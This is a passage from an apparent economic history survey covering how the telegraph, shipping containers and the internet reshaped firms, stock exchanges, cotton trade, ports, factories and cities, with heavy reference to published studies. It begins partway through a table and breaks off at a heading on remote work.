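| Steam boilers | only some | no | makers ran their own sales and service |
| Refrigerated meat | yes, but only until it spoils | yes, by grade | meatpackers ran their own distribution |

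Buyers in New York could order wheat without seeing it only after dealers agreed on grades. Meat was also graded and could be sold to many buyers, but it spoiled. The Chicago meatpackers Swift and Armour slaughtered cattle in the Midwest and sent the beef east in refrigerated railway cars, at half the cost of sending live animals. A delay anywhere could ruin a shipment, so the companies ran the whole chain themselves and used the telegraph to direct it. Each spent about $200,000 a year on messages.

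Large firms could also use the telegraph more cheaply than small ones. Telegraph companies charged by the word, and a firm with many branches could write a private code that packed a long instruction into a few words. By one comparison, a code that the explosives maker Du Pont used in the 1880s cost half as much to use as the general code it replaced.

The meat example shows a weakness in the test. By the usual definition of asset specificity, beef is close to wheat and should have traded in an open market. Yates and two colleagues added perishability as another kind of specificity, which makes the example fit. Yates also drew her cases from histories by Chandler and Du Boff rather than from a full list of industries, so they illustrate the argument more than they prove it. Her reasoning is still persuasive. American open markets handled more business than ever in the late nineteenth century,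 but Yates judges that the balance moved towards large firms.

### The stock exchanges of New York and London

An open market can be as concentrated as an industry of large firms. In the 1830s New York, Boston and Philadelphia each had a stock exchange that served mainly its own city. Garg (2024) explains in *The Telegraph and Stock Exchanges* that the telegraph made the three compete, because investors could now choose where to trade a share listed on more than one exchange. New York won the trade in shares of regional and then national interest, and the other two remained regional.

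Trading tends to concentrate on one exchange because of *liquidity*, the ease of finding someone to trade with at a fair price. Someone selling 500 railway shares in a small market may have to cut the price to attract a buyer, while in a busy one several buyers are probably waiting. Each new trader makes the busy market more attractive to the next. Distance had protected small exchanges from this, but the telegraph removed much of that protection. Hundreds of American exchanges opened and closed during the nineteenth century. By 1910, the economist Tomas Nonnenmacher reports, the New York Stock Exchange handled 90% of bond trading and two-thirds of share trading. The exchanges in Boston, Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco survived.

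Markets could therefore have equal prices even though trading was concentrated. In 1846 wheat and corn prices in Buffalo lagged New York's by four days. After the telegraph connected the two cities in 1848, prices moved together. Buffalo's merchants no longer had to wait for the news, but the price was still set in New York.

In Britain, the telegraph favoured the largest exchange because of political decisions, which John Handel describes in a chapter of *The Cambridge Global Handbook of Financial Infrastructure*, edited by Westermeier, Campbell-Verduyn and Brandl. The Post Office took over the country's telegraph companies in 1870 and had to cover its costs. Because stockbrokers sent many telegrams, the Post Office gave the exchanges their own telegraph offices and preferred access to the wires, and used the income to keep prices down for the public.

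In the 1880s, direct telegraph lines called "stock wires" were set up between the trading floor in London and those in Liverpool, Manchester, Glasgow, Leeds and Dublin. Companies increasingly listed their shares both locally and in London. This created opportunities for arbitrageurs, traders who buy a share where it is cheap and simultaneously sell it where it is expensive. London had far more buyers and sellers, so most of the business went there. A manager of the Liverpool exchange estimated that Liverpool sent London twenty times as much business as it got back.

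In the late 1880s several provincial exchanges tried to escape London's dominance by asking for direct wires to one another. The London exchange and some of the larger provincial ones opposed the plan. Dublin had already lost trade to the telegraph and feared that any new line would take more. The Post Office, which earned a great deal from London's brokers, refused the request and resolved to cut the direct lines between provincial offices that had no direct wire to the London exchange. This left Birmingham, Sheffield, Bradford and other smaller exchanges competing with each other for a connection to London.

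London's exchange also influenced who received prices. From 1872 the Exchange Telegraph Company ran a ticker, a machine that printed share prices on paper tape. The ticker brought in many smaller investors and brokers from outside the exchange. But *Material Politics of Finance* (2021) argues that the company and the exchange used apparently technical choices, such as where to put batteries and how to lay out circuits, to keep control of price information and distribute it unequally.

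The exchange had less power over lines to other countries. Cables between Europe and the Americas met in London, and many foreign companies listed their shares there. But London's connections with the continent were slow. Arbitrageurs in Milan and Rome often sent their orders to Berlin first, and on to London only if they could still make a profit. Vienna and Budapest had direct wires to Berlin but none to London.

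In 1890 the British government took over the company that ran the cables to Europe. The company had paid the London exchange £250 a year for offices there. The exchange threatened to charge the Post Office £500, but offered the space free if the Post Office connected the trading floor directly to those of Paris, Berlin, Amsterdam and other cities. The Post Office agreed, but then struggled for two decades with too few wires, machines that were hard to operate, and foreign telegraph services that had no reason to put British traders first.

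In 1900 a German company opened a cable from Emden to New York by way of the Azores, the first across the Atlantic to avoid Britain. It was busy enough that a second followed two years later. Liverpool had direct wires to France and Germany, but traffic from the whole north of England clogged them, and messages relayed through London reached Europe after London traders had acted. Some Liverpool brokers instead sent their orders to New York and back across the ocean on the German cable. This route was thousands of miles longer but faster, because the Atlantic lines were quiet when it was night in New York.

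The Post Office finally approved a plan for direct lines to six European exchanges in August 1913. War closed the exchanges a year later, and when the service opened in 1921 it reached only Paris and Amsterdam. London had lost some business to Berlin before the war but was still the largest market. Its position was safest at home, where one public body owned the wires and London was its best customer. Abroad, rival governments controlled the other end of the line and could build their own lines.

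The largest American cities also kept their lead. Du Boff writes that big cities grew faster than small ones between 1850 and 1900 in population, factory jobs and output, and that the ranking of cities by population stayed as it was before the telegraph. The last claim is too strong, because Chicago had about 30,000 people in 1850 and was the second-largest city by 1890. But Chicago owed its rise to the railways and to its grain and meat trades, which used the telegraph heavily. In 1884 a critic of Western Union told a Senate committee that messages between the New York and Chicago exchanges clogged the wires and crowded out smaller customers.

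### Cotton yarn and the spread of spinning mills

The result was different in manufacturing abroad. Britain dominated the cotton textile trade for most of the nineteenth century, and in the late 1870s its cotton textile exports were worth about 24 times those of the Netherlands, the next largest exporter. If instant communication only strengthened leaders, it should have made Britain's lead more secure.

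In *Spinning the Web*, Juhász and Steinwender (2018) studied how the telegraph changed Britain's cotton exports to 72 countries between 1845 and 1880. Spinners twist cotton into yarn, weavers turn the yarn into plain cloth, and finishers bleach, dye or print the cloth. Britain exported yarn, plain cloth and finished cloth, and its customs records listed them separately.

The products differed in *codifiability*, which is how fully a buyer can specify a product in words when ordering from afar. Yarn came in standard thicknesses, each with a number. Plain cloth had no such standard, but a buyer could give its width, weave and type of yarn. Printed cloth was too hard to describe in words, so merchants posted samples. A telegraph codebook for the cotton trade has short codes for the thickness of yarn and longer instructions for plain cloth, but nothing that tells a supplier how to finish the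 cloth. For printed cloth, buyers could use the telegraph only to discuss prices, terms and samples already in the post.

Countries that traded more with Britain might have received cables sooner, so Juhász and Steinwender predicted each country's connection date from something unrelated to trade, the ruggedness of the sea floor along its shortest route to London. A cable hanging between two underwater peaks could snap, and nobody at the time could map the sea bed in detail, so countries with more rugged routes tended to get a working connection later. The researchers also allowed for each country's distance from London. They measured the speed of news using *Lloyd's List*, a London paper that printed reports of ships in foreign ports.

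When messages took 1% less time, a country imported about 0.27% more yarn and 0.13% more plain cloth from Britain. The estimate for finished cloth was 0.03%, too small to distinguish from zero. A country whose message time fell by the average amount therefore bought about 10.6% more British yarn and 5% more plain cloth, but only 1.2% more finished cloth.

Codifiability may not be the only reason for this order. Yarn was also the most basic of the three products, and buyers may have responded more to any fall in its cost. Juhász and Steinwender tested this with the speed of the mail, which carried the samples. If buyers of yarn were just more sensitive to cost, faster mail should also have helped yarn most. The estimates instead suggest that it helped finished cloth most, but they are too imprecise to settle the matter. The increase in imports is also smaller and statistically uncertain when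 measured by value rather than quantity, probably because yarn became cheaper.

The telegraph's later effect mattered more for Britain. A country's yarn imports kept rising for up to ten years after it was connected, then appear to have declined as countries that had bought British yarn began to spin their own. Countries connected earlier had added more mechanical spindles per person by 1880, and the pattern held in 1890, 1900 and 1910. Connection dates did not predict how many spindles countries had in 1845, before the cables, so it is less likely that the countries connected early were already ahead.

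The new mills bought their machines from Britain, but they also needed managers who understood the business. Merchants who had imported yarn knew which kinds local weavers wanted and where to sell them. Juhász and Steinwender compared a list of Bombay merchants from 1886–87 with the city's mill managers in 1925. Between 28% and 46% of the managers matched a merchant, depending on how strictly the researchers compared names. About half of the matches were British firms and half were local. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Their estimates show which countries built mills faster, but not how much the telegraph reduced Britain's lead.

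Shares and yarn were both easy to specify by telegraph, yet share trading concentrated in New York and London while spinning spread abroad. Share trading concentrated because each trader gains from the presence of the others and pays almost nothing to send an order to the market. Spinning spread because a mill needs machines, workers and weavers to buy its yarn, and a country that could import the machines could often supply the rest. Being easy to describe allowed both products to be traded at a distance, as it later did for office work sold over the internet, but it didn't determine where the work was done.

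### From 75 telegraph companies to one

The telegraph industry itself began with fierce competition. Morse had failed to sell his patent to the government, so his partners sold the right to use it route by route to local investors. Rival inventors Royal House and Alexander Bain brought out their own machines. In 1851 the census counted 75 companies with about 21,000 miles of wire. Four of them competed between New York and Buffalo, and rates there fell by more than half. Competition among three companies between Boston and New York drove the price to one cent a word, according to History of Computer Communications.

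Although companies competed on each route, long-distance service was unreliable. A message from Boston to St Louis might pass through five companies, any of which could garble or lose it, and none took the blame. Most customers were businesses, for whom a message with the wrong price could be worse than no message. A company that owned the whole route could offer better service, and a newcomer could match it only by building a network of similar size.

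Companies began to merge, partly for this reason and partly to stop competing on price. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that Bain's machine infringed Morse's patent, and the companies that used it merged with Morse lines. By 1857 the six largest regional companies had signed a pooling agreement known as the Treaty of Six Nations. Only two of the six, Western Union and the American Telegraph Company, were left by 1864. Western Union absorbed American Telegraph and a newer competitor, the United States Telegraph Company, in 1866.

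Western Union then had more than 90% of the market, making it the country's first nationwide industrial monopoly. Customers benefited in some ways. The average price of a message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, and the number of messages rose from 5.8 million to 63.2 million. But 30 to 40% of the company's revenue was profit, which suggests that competition could have pushed prices lower. Almost every session of Congress considered bills to regulate the company or set up a government telegraph, and the company's lobbyists stopped nearly all of them.

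Rival telegraph companies never displaced Western Union. The financier Jay Gould built one in 1874 and used it to win control of Western Union, and the two companies merged in 1881. The Postal Telegraph Company, which began in the 1880s by buying bankrupt lines, held 10 to 20% of the market at various times.

The main threat to Western Union came from the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876 and offered Western Union the patent for $100,000, but the company turned it down. At first the telephone did not threaten long-distance telegrams, and even in 1900 local calls were 97% of the telephone business. Western Union could still have bought control of Bell's successor, AT&T, in the 1890s, but its managers preferred to pay higher dividends. In 1909 AT&T bought control of Western Union instead, and gave it up four years later under pressure from the Justice Department. Western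 Union absorbed Postal, its last important rival, in 1945. By then AT&T's annual revenue was about ten times that of the whole domestic telegraph business.

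## Containerization, ports and the movement of factories

The telegraph let a merchant order goods from another continent in a day, but ninety years later dockworkers still loaded most of those goods by hand. Gangs of men moved bales, sacks, barrels and crates piece by piece between truck, pier and ship. The shipping container removed most of that work. It is a standard-size metal box that a factory can fill and lock, and that trucks, trains and ships can carry without anyone unpacking it on the way.

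In April 1956 Malcolm McLean, who owned an American trucking company, sent 58 aluminium truck bodies from Newark, New Jersey, to Houston on an old tanker. *The Box*, Marc Levinson's history of the container, describes the voyage. For the next decade most container traffic ran between American ports. Regular international services began in 1966, and by the end of the 1960s an international standard had set the size of the boxes and the fittings that cranes grip.

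### Cheaper handling and bigger ships

Most of the savings from containerization came in port. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) cites an estimate for a 1960 shipment of medicine, one truckload going from Chicago to the French city of Nancy, in which port costs, mainly wages, came to half of the total. Loading alone cost about $5.86 a tonne for loose cargo in the mid-1950s and about $0.16 a tonne for containers, according to Levinson's figures, as reported by Economics Online.

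Before containerization, ships spent about two-thirds of their time in port. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average stay at one port fell from 8 days to 11 hours. A ship earns nothing while it sits in port, so shorter stays made larger ships worth building, and the average new container ship was five times as big in 1990 as in 1960. Larger ships lowered costs further. By one estimate, doubling a ship's capacity from 2,500 to 5,000 twenty-foot containers halves the cost per container.

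Locked containers were also harder to steal from. Brooks and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves took about a quarter of cargo before containers and almost none afterwards. A quarter seems too high for cargo in general, but some goods were certainly at risk, such as Scotch whisky, which was carried on the first international container voyage.

Freight rates fell only a little, according to two studies that Brooks and colleagues discuss, but freight rates don't include the cost of waiting. The economists David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimate that each day in transit costs between 0.6% and 2.1% of the value of the goods. At that rate, cutting a stay in port from 8 days to 11 hours saves between 4.5% and 16% of the value of goods that would have waited the whole time. Many countries charge tariffs of about that size.

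### What port cities expected

The new container ships needed deep water and their terminals needed land, and few ports had planned for either. In 1938 a British book on seaports took a channel 30 feet deep as the standard for modern ships. In another book on seaports, F. W. Morgan wrote in 1952 that a port's ability to berth the largest liners had little to do with its normal importance. Most ports had narrow piers that stuck out into the water, close to the centre of a city. A container terminal has giant cranes along the wharf and acres of open ground behind them, where trucks pick up and drop off containers. The port of Seattle quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973 as it converted to containers.

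Some ports spent heavily to attract container ships, while others built traditional piers and warehouses, hoping the container was a fad. Levinson writes that dockworkers' unions went on strike against containers in dozens of harbours. In his view, doubts about the container ended only when the United States used containers to supply its forces in Vietnam.

### New York loses its docks and its factories

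In 1956 Manhattan was the largest port in the world. Manufacturers had crowded the waterfront to be close to shipping, according to the Citizens Budget Commission's *Righting the Ship*. But the piers were old and hard to reach. Barges had to ferry railway cars across the harbour, and trucks had to drive through congested streets, according to Danny Reviews' summary of Levinson's book. In 1963 the city's port council estimated that it cost $10 to handle a ton of general cargo in New York and $5 in Baltimore.

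New York City owned many of the piers, while a separate agency, the Port of New York Authority, worked for the states of New York and New Jersey. When people suggested in 1946 that the agency improve the docks, the city's commissioner of marine and aviation replied, "The Port Authority has nothing to do with the Port of New York." The agency invested across the harbour in Newark instead, and from the mid-1950s planned a second terminal on empty land in neighbouring Elizabeth. The city went on rebuilding piers in Manhattan and Brooklyn.

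In 1960 more than 75% of cargo entering the New York area came ashore in Manhattan or Brooklyn. By 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey, according to Peter Orszag in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*. The city rebuilt four piers near 14th Street at great expense in 1963, but by the mid-1970s they were useless for freight, and they are now a sports complex. The dockworkers' union also tried to keep the work. In 1969 it won the right to pack and unpack containers holding several customers' shipments to or from places within 50 miles of the port, but this covered only a fifth of container traffic.

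The New York region kept its port, which now covers more than 2,000 acres of Newark and Elizabeth and handles a third of the cargo that reaches the East Coast, according to Choose New Jersey's promotional article *How Port Newark Moves the World*. But the city lost its docks and many of the factories beside them, and Levinson's *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006) argues that the two losses were connected. Manufacturers in Brooklyn had put up with high costs and cramped buildings to be near the piers. Once a truck could take a sealed container from a distant factory straight to the ship, being near the piers saved very little. Levinson calls the container a major contributor to the collapse of the city's industrial base between 1967 and 1975.

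He also observes that histories of New York's decline in those years almost never mention the port. Trucks and new highways were already drawing factories out of crowded cities, and Chicago and Detroit lost factory jobs in the same period without losing a major seaport. The container probably sped up a move that had begun without it. It also exposed the factories that stayed to much more distant rivals. By the end of the century, factories in Malaysia could deliver blouses to Macy's in Manhattan more cheaply than workshops in the garment district a few streets away.

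### American counties near container ports

A port might have built a container terminal because the area around it was already growing. To estimate the effect of the terminals themselves, Brooks and colleagues needed a reason for building one that was unrelated to local growth, and they used water depth. Container ships sit lower in the water than the ships they replaced, and dredging a harbour is expensive, so ports that were already deep could convert more cheaply. Since depths beyond 30 feet had brought little advantage before 1956, the researchers classed a port as very deep if it had at least 30 feet of water in 1953. They then used each county's distance from a very deep port to predict its distance from a container port.

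A comparison of 3,023 counties found that the population of those within 100 kilometres of a container port grew an additional 70% between 1950 and 2010, relative to counties more than 300 kilometres from one. A county that would otherwise have reached 100,000 people reached about 170,000. The effect was about half as large between 100 and 200 kilometres away and faded out at around 300. These estimates are imprecise, and the figure for the nearest counties could be anywhere from about 20% to 140%.

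Two tests support the method. Between 1910 and 1950, before containers, counties near very deep ports grew no faster than others. Around the Great Lakes, where shallow ports built container terminals anyway, depth did not predict growth after 1950 either. If deep water had helped an area other than through containers, the effect should have appeared in at least one of these comparisons.

The gains went mostly to places that had not been leaders. About half of the growth within 100 kilometres of a port, and nearly all of it further out, was in counties where manufacturing's share of jobs was below average in 1956. Thinly populated counties also gained more than dense ones, because they had cheap land for terminals and their firms, with few customers nearby, had more to gain from reaching distant markets.

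However, being near a container port did not help a county keep its factories. Manufacturing's share of jobs fell by about 21 percentage points in the average American county between 1956 and 2011, and it fell about as fast near the ports as elsewhere. Average pay per worker changed little, although household incomes rose. Levinson credits the port of Los Angeles with keeping that city strong in manufacturing through the 1970s and 1980s, but Los Angeles seems to have been unusual. A terminal makes it cheaper for local factories to export, but it lowers delivery costs just as much for their foreign competitors.

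### Why port cities themselves did not grow

Ducruet and colleagues studied 553 port cities around the world between 1950 and 1990, counting ships in records from the insurance market Lloyd's. They used maps of the sea floor to measure natural depth 3 to 5 kilometres from each port, because dredgers usually clear only narrow channels that far out. Deep ports began to attract more ships than shallow ones only from 1970, when containers were spreading worldwide. The increase was smaller in cities constrained by water, wetland or steep hills, which had little room for a terminal.

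Doubling a city's shipping raised its population by an estimated 0.4%, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although the data would also fit a gain or loss of around 10%. The proposed explanation is that better access to markets attracts firms and workers, but terminals take up land that other businesses and housing could use, and they bring noise, trucks and polluted air. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam occupy more than 30% of their metropolitan areas, and shipping produces more than half of Hong Kong's sulphur dioxide emissions.

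The same study also estimated the gain to the world. The researchers built a model of trade among 2,636 cities, matched it to 1990 data, and then raised the cost of handling goods in port to what it might have been without containers. They found that containers had increased world welfare, a measure of how well off people are, by 3.4%. The gain was slightly larger, at 3.55%, in a version of the model in which ports could expand without using any land. The 3.4% estimate assumes that containers had cut these handling costs by 25% by 1990, and it leaves out savings on land, where trucks and trains could also exchange containers more easily.

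The American growth of 70% and the worldwide result of about zero are compatible because they describe different areas around ports. Brooks and colleagues count everyone within 100 kilometres of a port, including people in a town 60 kilometres away that gets cheaper shipping without giving up land or breathing the fumes. Ducruet and colleagues count only the built-up area that contains the port, where the port takes up land and residents breathe its fumes. In a later article, *How Containerization Reshaped Global Trade*, Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2025) conclude that ports do not make their own cities grow but that nearby cities gain.

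The places studied also differ in size and country. Ducruet and colleagues study cities that reached 100,000 people at some point, whereas much of the American growth was in thinly populated counties. Their sample has only 40 American cities, too few for a reliable separate estimate, but the estimated effect on population is slightly negative when North America is excluded. American port cities may therefore have done better than most.

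Ports have meanwhile moved away from city centres. Ducruet and Polo Martín (2025), in *Port-city evolution in the long run (1880-2020)*, found that the average distance between a port and the centre of its city rose from 4.9 kilometres in 1880 to 10.1 in 2020, with the fastest growth after 1960. Some of the increase came from cities spreading outwards and absorbing ports that were once separate towns. City size also became a much weaker predictor of ship traffic, as the correlation between the two fell from 0.66 in 1946 to 0.33 in 2020.

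### World trade and the factories of East Asia

Estimates of how much the container increased trade between countries vary enormously. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) uses the fact that countries built container facilities at their ports and railways at different times, and compares trade between pairs of countries that could exchange containers with trade between pairs that could not. Brooks and colleagues report the result as an increase of more than 1,000% over the 15 years after 1966. World trade as a whole grew far less than that after inflation, so the figure makes more sense as a comparison between pairs of countries than as a total. Countries that built container terminals early may also have been those whose trade was about to grow for other reasons.

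Ducruet and colleagues' model gives a more plausible figure for the whole world. In it, containers account for about 4 points of the 15-percentage-point rise in trade relative to world output between 1960 and 1990.

The contents of the containers are better evidence of what happened to factories. In 1998 fewer than a third of the containers entering the United States through southern California held consumer goods, and most of the rest carried parts and materials for further processing in factories (Levinson 2006, *Thinking Out of the Box*). A company could make each component wherever it was cheapest and assemble the product in a country with low wages. Distance mattered less than before, since doubling the length of a voyage, for example by shipping to Los Angeles from Hong Kong instead of Tokyo, raised the shipping cost by only 18%. This resembles the late stage of Krugman and Venables'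 model, in which cheap transport lets factories leave the industrial core for places with lower wages.

East Asia was well placed to receive factories. In 1968 the first ships built only for containers cut the round trip between Tokyo and Los Angeles to 30 days, 23 of them at sea, according to Ducruet and Itoh (2020). Hamburg, Germany's largest port, handled 11 million tons of general cargo in 1960 and more than 40 million in 1996, over half of it from Asia. Levinson argues that the Pacific Rim became the world's workshop for consumer goods largely because its big container ports gave it some of the lowest shipping costs anywhere, and that low shipping costs also destroyed many factory jobs in North America, Western Europe and Japan.

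No study of factories' move to Asia isolates the container's role as neatly as Brooks and colleagues did with port depth. Japan was already a large exporter before container ships crossed the Pacific, and its government, like those of South Korea and Taiwan, promoted export industries. China's exports took off only after it began to open its economy in 1978, by which time container ships had been available for a decade. The container made it cheap to serve American customers from Asia, but it doesn't explain why some Asian countries were ready to do so before others.

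Some leading firms in rich countries gained when factories moved abroad. Retailers such as Walmart and manufacturers such as Dell built their businesses around goods that arrived just in time. Levinson calculates that American firms held about $1 trillion less inventory in 2004 than they would have at 1980s rates, which saved them $80–90 billion a year in interest. Their customers paid lower prices. The workers who had made the goods suffered much of the harm, because factories could now move abroad more easily than workers could.

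### Why many poor countries gained little

Loading a ship used to be expensive everywhere. The container removed much of that shared cost, so the costs that differ from place to place came to matter more. Levinson cites a study in which sending a container from Baltimore to Durban, South Africa, cost $2,500, and taking it another 215 miles by road to Maseru, the capital of landlocked Lesotho, cost $7,500 more. Another study he cites found that being landlocked raises a country's average shipping costs by half. Inland regions of coastal countries face the same problem. In 2002 the World Bank reported that moving a container from central China to the coast cost three times as much as shipping it from there to America.

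Container shipping also gets cheaper with volume. A busy port can fill large ships, which lowers the cost per container and attracts exporters, whose goods fill more ships. A country with little trade has small ships, infrequent sailings and higher prices, which discourage the factories that might have increased its trade. Levinson writes that even very low wages will not attract manufacturers to African countries with inefficient ports and few container services. Unbalanced trade adds to the cost. In 1998 nearly three-quarters of the containers going from the Caribbean islands to the United States were empty, so the shipping charges on the islands' imports of food and consumer goods had to cover the return trip as well.

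Some evidence points the other way. In a 2020 draft of their study, Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues found that initially poorer countries gained more from containers because they were relatively well suited to developing ports. The main text of their 2024 published article doesn't repeat this finding. Even if it is right, it describes an average, and landlocked Lesotho is in a very different position from a poor country with a good harbour.

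### A few hubs and a few shipping lines

Factories spread out, but the network that served them became more concentrated. The largest ships save money only when they are nearly full, so shipping lines send them to a few large ports, called hubs, and smaller vessels carry containers between the hubs and other ports. *Ports, Technology and Inter-City Trade* (Juhász, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) finds that the top ports handle a very large share of world shipping, although which ports are in that group changes. Activity among lower-ranked ports has become more dispersed. *Transshipment Hubs, Trade, and Supply Chains* (Do, Ganapati and colleagues, 2025) finds that most American imports, especially those from smaller countries, change ships at a hub on the way. Hubs earn handling fees, and the passing traffic also leads them to import more from the countries they serve and to export more goods made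 with those imports.

Containerization changed the ranking of established ports more than it made room for new ones. Of the ten largest American ports in 1955, Manhattan and Newport News never adopted containers, and only Norfolk and Los Angeles are in the top ten today. But 21 of today's 25 largest American ports were already in the top 25 before the container. Elsewhere, Busan in South Korea grew from a minor harbour into one of the world's largest ports, and Felixstowe in England became a major port where there had been almost nothing.

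Shipping lines also became fewer and larger. Handling cargo by hand took many workers and little equipment, but container shipping requires an enormous investment before the first voyage. A line that runs ten of the largest ships between Asia and Europe has to supply at least 400,000 twenty-foot containers as well as the ships, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Ports and Container Shipping*. Levinson writes that the cost of converting to containers ruined lines that had been in business for a century. The ten largest lines now operate more than four-fifths of the world's container-ship capacity.

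Size has not usually made container lines very profitable. Outside crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, they have tended to earn less than other logistics businesses. A likely reason is that a standard box travels equally well on any line's ships, so customers can switch easily and lines cut prices to fill their expensive ships.

Chinese state-owned companies run terminals that handle a growing share of world shipping. Juhász and colleagues find that these companies increase overall activity at the ports where they operate, but that Chinese ships get most of the efficiency gains. In a simulation based on the 1990 economy, Ducruet and colleagues cut handling costs by 10% at 24 ports in Asia, Africa and Europe where China has invested. Singapore, which was not one of them, lost about half of its shipping to its neighbours, but its income rose by about 1% because other businesses made better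 use of the land its port no longer needed.

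## The internet, cities and office work sold abroad

Containers made it cheap to move goods. The internet, which opened to ordinary businesses in the mid-1990s, made it cheap to move words, figures and computer code, and with them much office work. According to Goff, who reviews research on cities, the journalist Frances Cairncross predicted in *The Death of Distance* (1997) that people would do much more from home, including their jobs, and that cities would matter less. Other writers predicted rural "telecottages", a world without borders and the end of the city. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), the columnist Thomas Friedman applied the idea to nations, arguing that workers in India and China could now compete for the same jobs as Americans.

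### Why cheap communication might help cities

Gaspar and Glaeser questioned this reasoning in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, a year before Cairncross's book came out. They treat a city as a way to reduce the travel needed to meet people. Better telecommunications replace some meetings with calls and e-mails, which makes cities less useful. But they also let people keep up more relationships, many of which lead to meetings. An architect with ten clients might meet each of them once a month. If e-mail halved the meetings with each client but let the architect serve 25 clients, the total would rise to 12 or 13 meetings a month. Gaspar and Glaeser's data suggested that telecommunications helped cities, or at least did not replace them to any great extent.

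Tranos and Ioannides (2021) point out in *Ubiquitous digital technologies and spatial structure; an update* that the argument assumes meeting in person is better than any electronic contact. Without that assumption, the prediction reverses. The assumption was safer in 1996 than it is now, when video calls are cheap and clear.

Early evidence on e-mail fitted Gaspar and Glaeser's view. The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* used a national survey to show that e-mail was most common in the largest cities, even after allowing for differences in education. If e-mail mainly replaced living near people, those who lived far from others should have taken it up first.

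Cheap communication can also help one city and harm another. Glaeser and Ponzetto, in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, observe that of the twenty American cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle lost population over the next thirty years, mainly because factories left. Information technology made leaving easier, since managers could stay in the old cities and run a plant somewhere cheaper. But it also gave a bank or a design firm in New York more customers in distant places for its ideas. They therefore expect cheap communication to help places that produce ideas more than places that produce goods.

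### Business internet use and local wages

Many people hoped the internet would help remote places most, because they had the most distance to overcome. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) were the first to test this. Their paper, *The Internet and Local Wages*, compared wage growth across about 3,000 American counties between 1995 and 2000, when firms first went online in large numbers. They studied advanced uses that take skilled staff to install and run, such as systems that connect a company with its suppliers and customers. They excluded e-mail and web browsing, which firms in thinly populated areas had adopted especially readily. Their data covered nearly 87,000 private companies with more than 100 employees, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012).

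Advanced internet use was associated with substantial wage growth in only 163 counties, about 6% of the total. These counties all had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that used computers heavily. Average wages there rose by 28%, compared with 20% elsewhere, and internet investment accounts for more than half of the difference. In the other counties, wages were unrelated to how much local firms invested in the internet.

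Forman and colleagues attribute this to advantages the 163 counties already had. A firm with large databases could connect them to the internet fairly cheaply, but it needed skilled people nearby to do the work. Big cities had both the firms and the skilled people, along with the pool of workers and suppliers that Marshall described. An educated workforce was not enough without the other advantages.

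The late 1990s were boom years for these counties, so something other than internet investment might have raised their wages. Forman and colleagues found that the wage gap began to follow internet investment only in 1996, once businesses had started to go online. They got similar results when they predicted each county's investment from outside factors, such as its mix of industries. These checks help, but the stock-market boom in technology companies came at about the same time and enriched many of the same places. The study also stops after five years, before many workers had time to move or retrain.

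*Information Technology and the Distribution of Inventive Activity* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2014) found that patenting became more concentrated in the leading counties between the early 1990s and the early 2000s. But patents grew faster in counties that had not been leaders and then adopted the internet heavily. The internet therefore seems to have slowed the concentration of invention without stopping it.

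### Internet use and the size of cities

If distance had stopped mattering, people should also have spread out from the largest cities. Economists measure this with a simple relation between a city's size and its rank in its country:

log(rank) = constant − ζ × log(size)

If ζ is 1 and the largest city has 10 million people, the second largest has 5 million and the third 3.3 million. If ζ is 0.8, the second has 4.2 million and the third 2.5 million. A lower ζ therefore means a larger share of the population lives in the biggest cities.

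Ioannides and colleagues (2008) used this measure in *The effect of information and communication technologies on urban structure* and found that countries with more telephone lines per person had more evenly sized cities. Their evidence on the internet was weaker but pointed the same way. In *ICT and cities revisited*, Tranos and Ioannides (2020) found the same pattern in newer data for landlines, mobile phones and the internet. A year later, the same two researchers found instead that wider use of these technologies concentrates people in larger cities.

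Tranos and Ioannides attribute the conflict mainly to how the two datasets define a city. Their 2020 paper took populations from a website that collects national figures, and countries draw city boundaries differently. The 2021 paper used United Nations figures for urban areas of at least 300,000 people, which are probably more consistent but leave out smaller places. Tranos and Ioannides therefore added detailed data for the United States and for England and Wales. American cities with more internet use moved up the national ranking, as did English and Welsh towns with faster downloads, and there is some evidence that smaller places gained most.

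*Can the internet reshape the national city size distribution?* offers another way to reconcile the results. Using the same definition of a city across nearly 100 countries, it finds that the internet spreads people out at first, then concentrates them once most of the population is online.

Whichever result is right, the relative sizes of cities hardly changed as enormous numbers of people went online. In the United Nations data, Canada's ζ fell from 1.06 in 2000 to 1.02 in 2016, and Brazil's was 0.93 in both 2000 and 2018.

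### How jobs in new technologies spread

The internet was one of many technologies that began in a few American cities. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, traced where such technologies started and where the jobs went afterwards. They searched American patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970, such as "cloud computing", and used Wikipedia to remove those that did not name a technology, which left 1,286. They then searched online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of these technologies. To identify the technologies that mattered most to business, they counted mentions in executives' calls with investors.

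Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, from Boston to Washington, produced 56% of the most important technologies. Jobs then spread from there. A measure of how unevenly they were distributed across 917 urban areas fell by 18.5% in the first ten years. At that pace, a technology needs more than 50 years to spread fully.

Less skilled jobs spread first. When a technology was new, 57% of the jobs advertised required a college degree, and thirty years later about 50% did. Jobs using the technology moved to other cities, while jobs researching, developing and producing it stayed near where it began. The pioneering places kept an unusually large share of the skilled jobs for about four decades.

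Job advertisements show which jobs employers wanted to fill, whether or not they filled them, and leave out the jobs that a technology destroyed. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it, as they have with electricity, so Kalyani and colleagues may understate how far older technologies have spread. Their results still show why a region can gain thousands of jobs from a technology without catching up with the place that invented it.

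### Remote work after 2020

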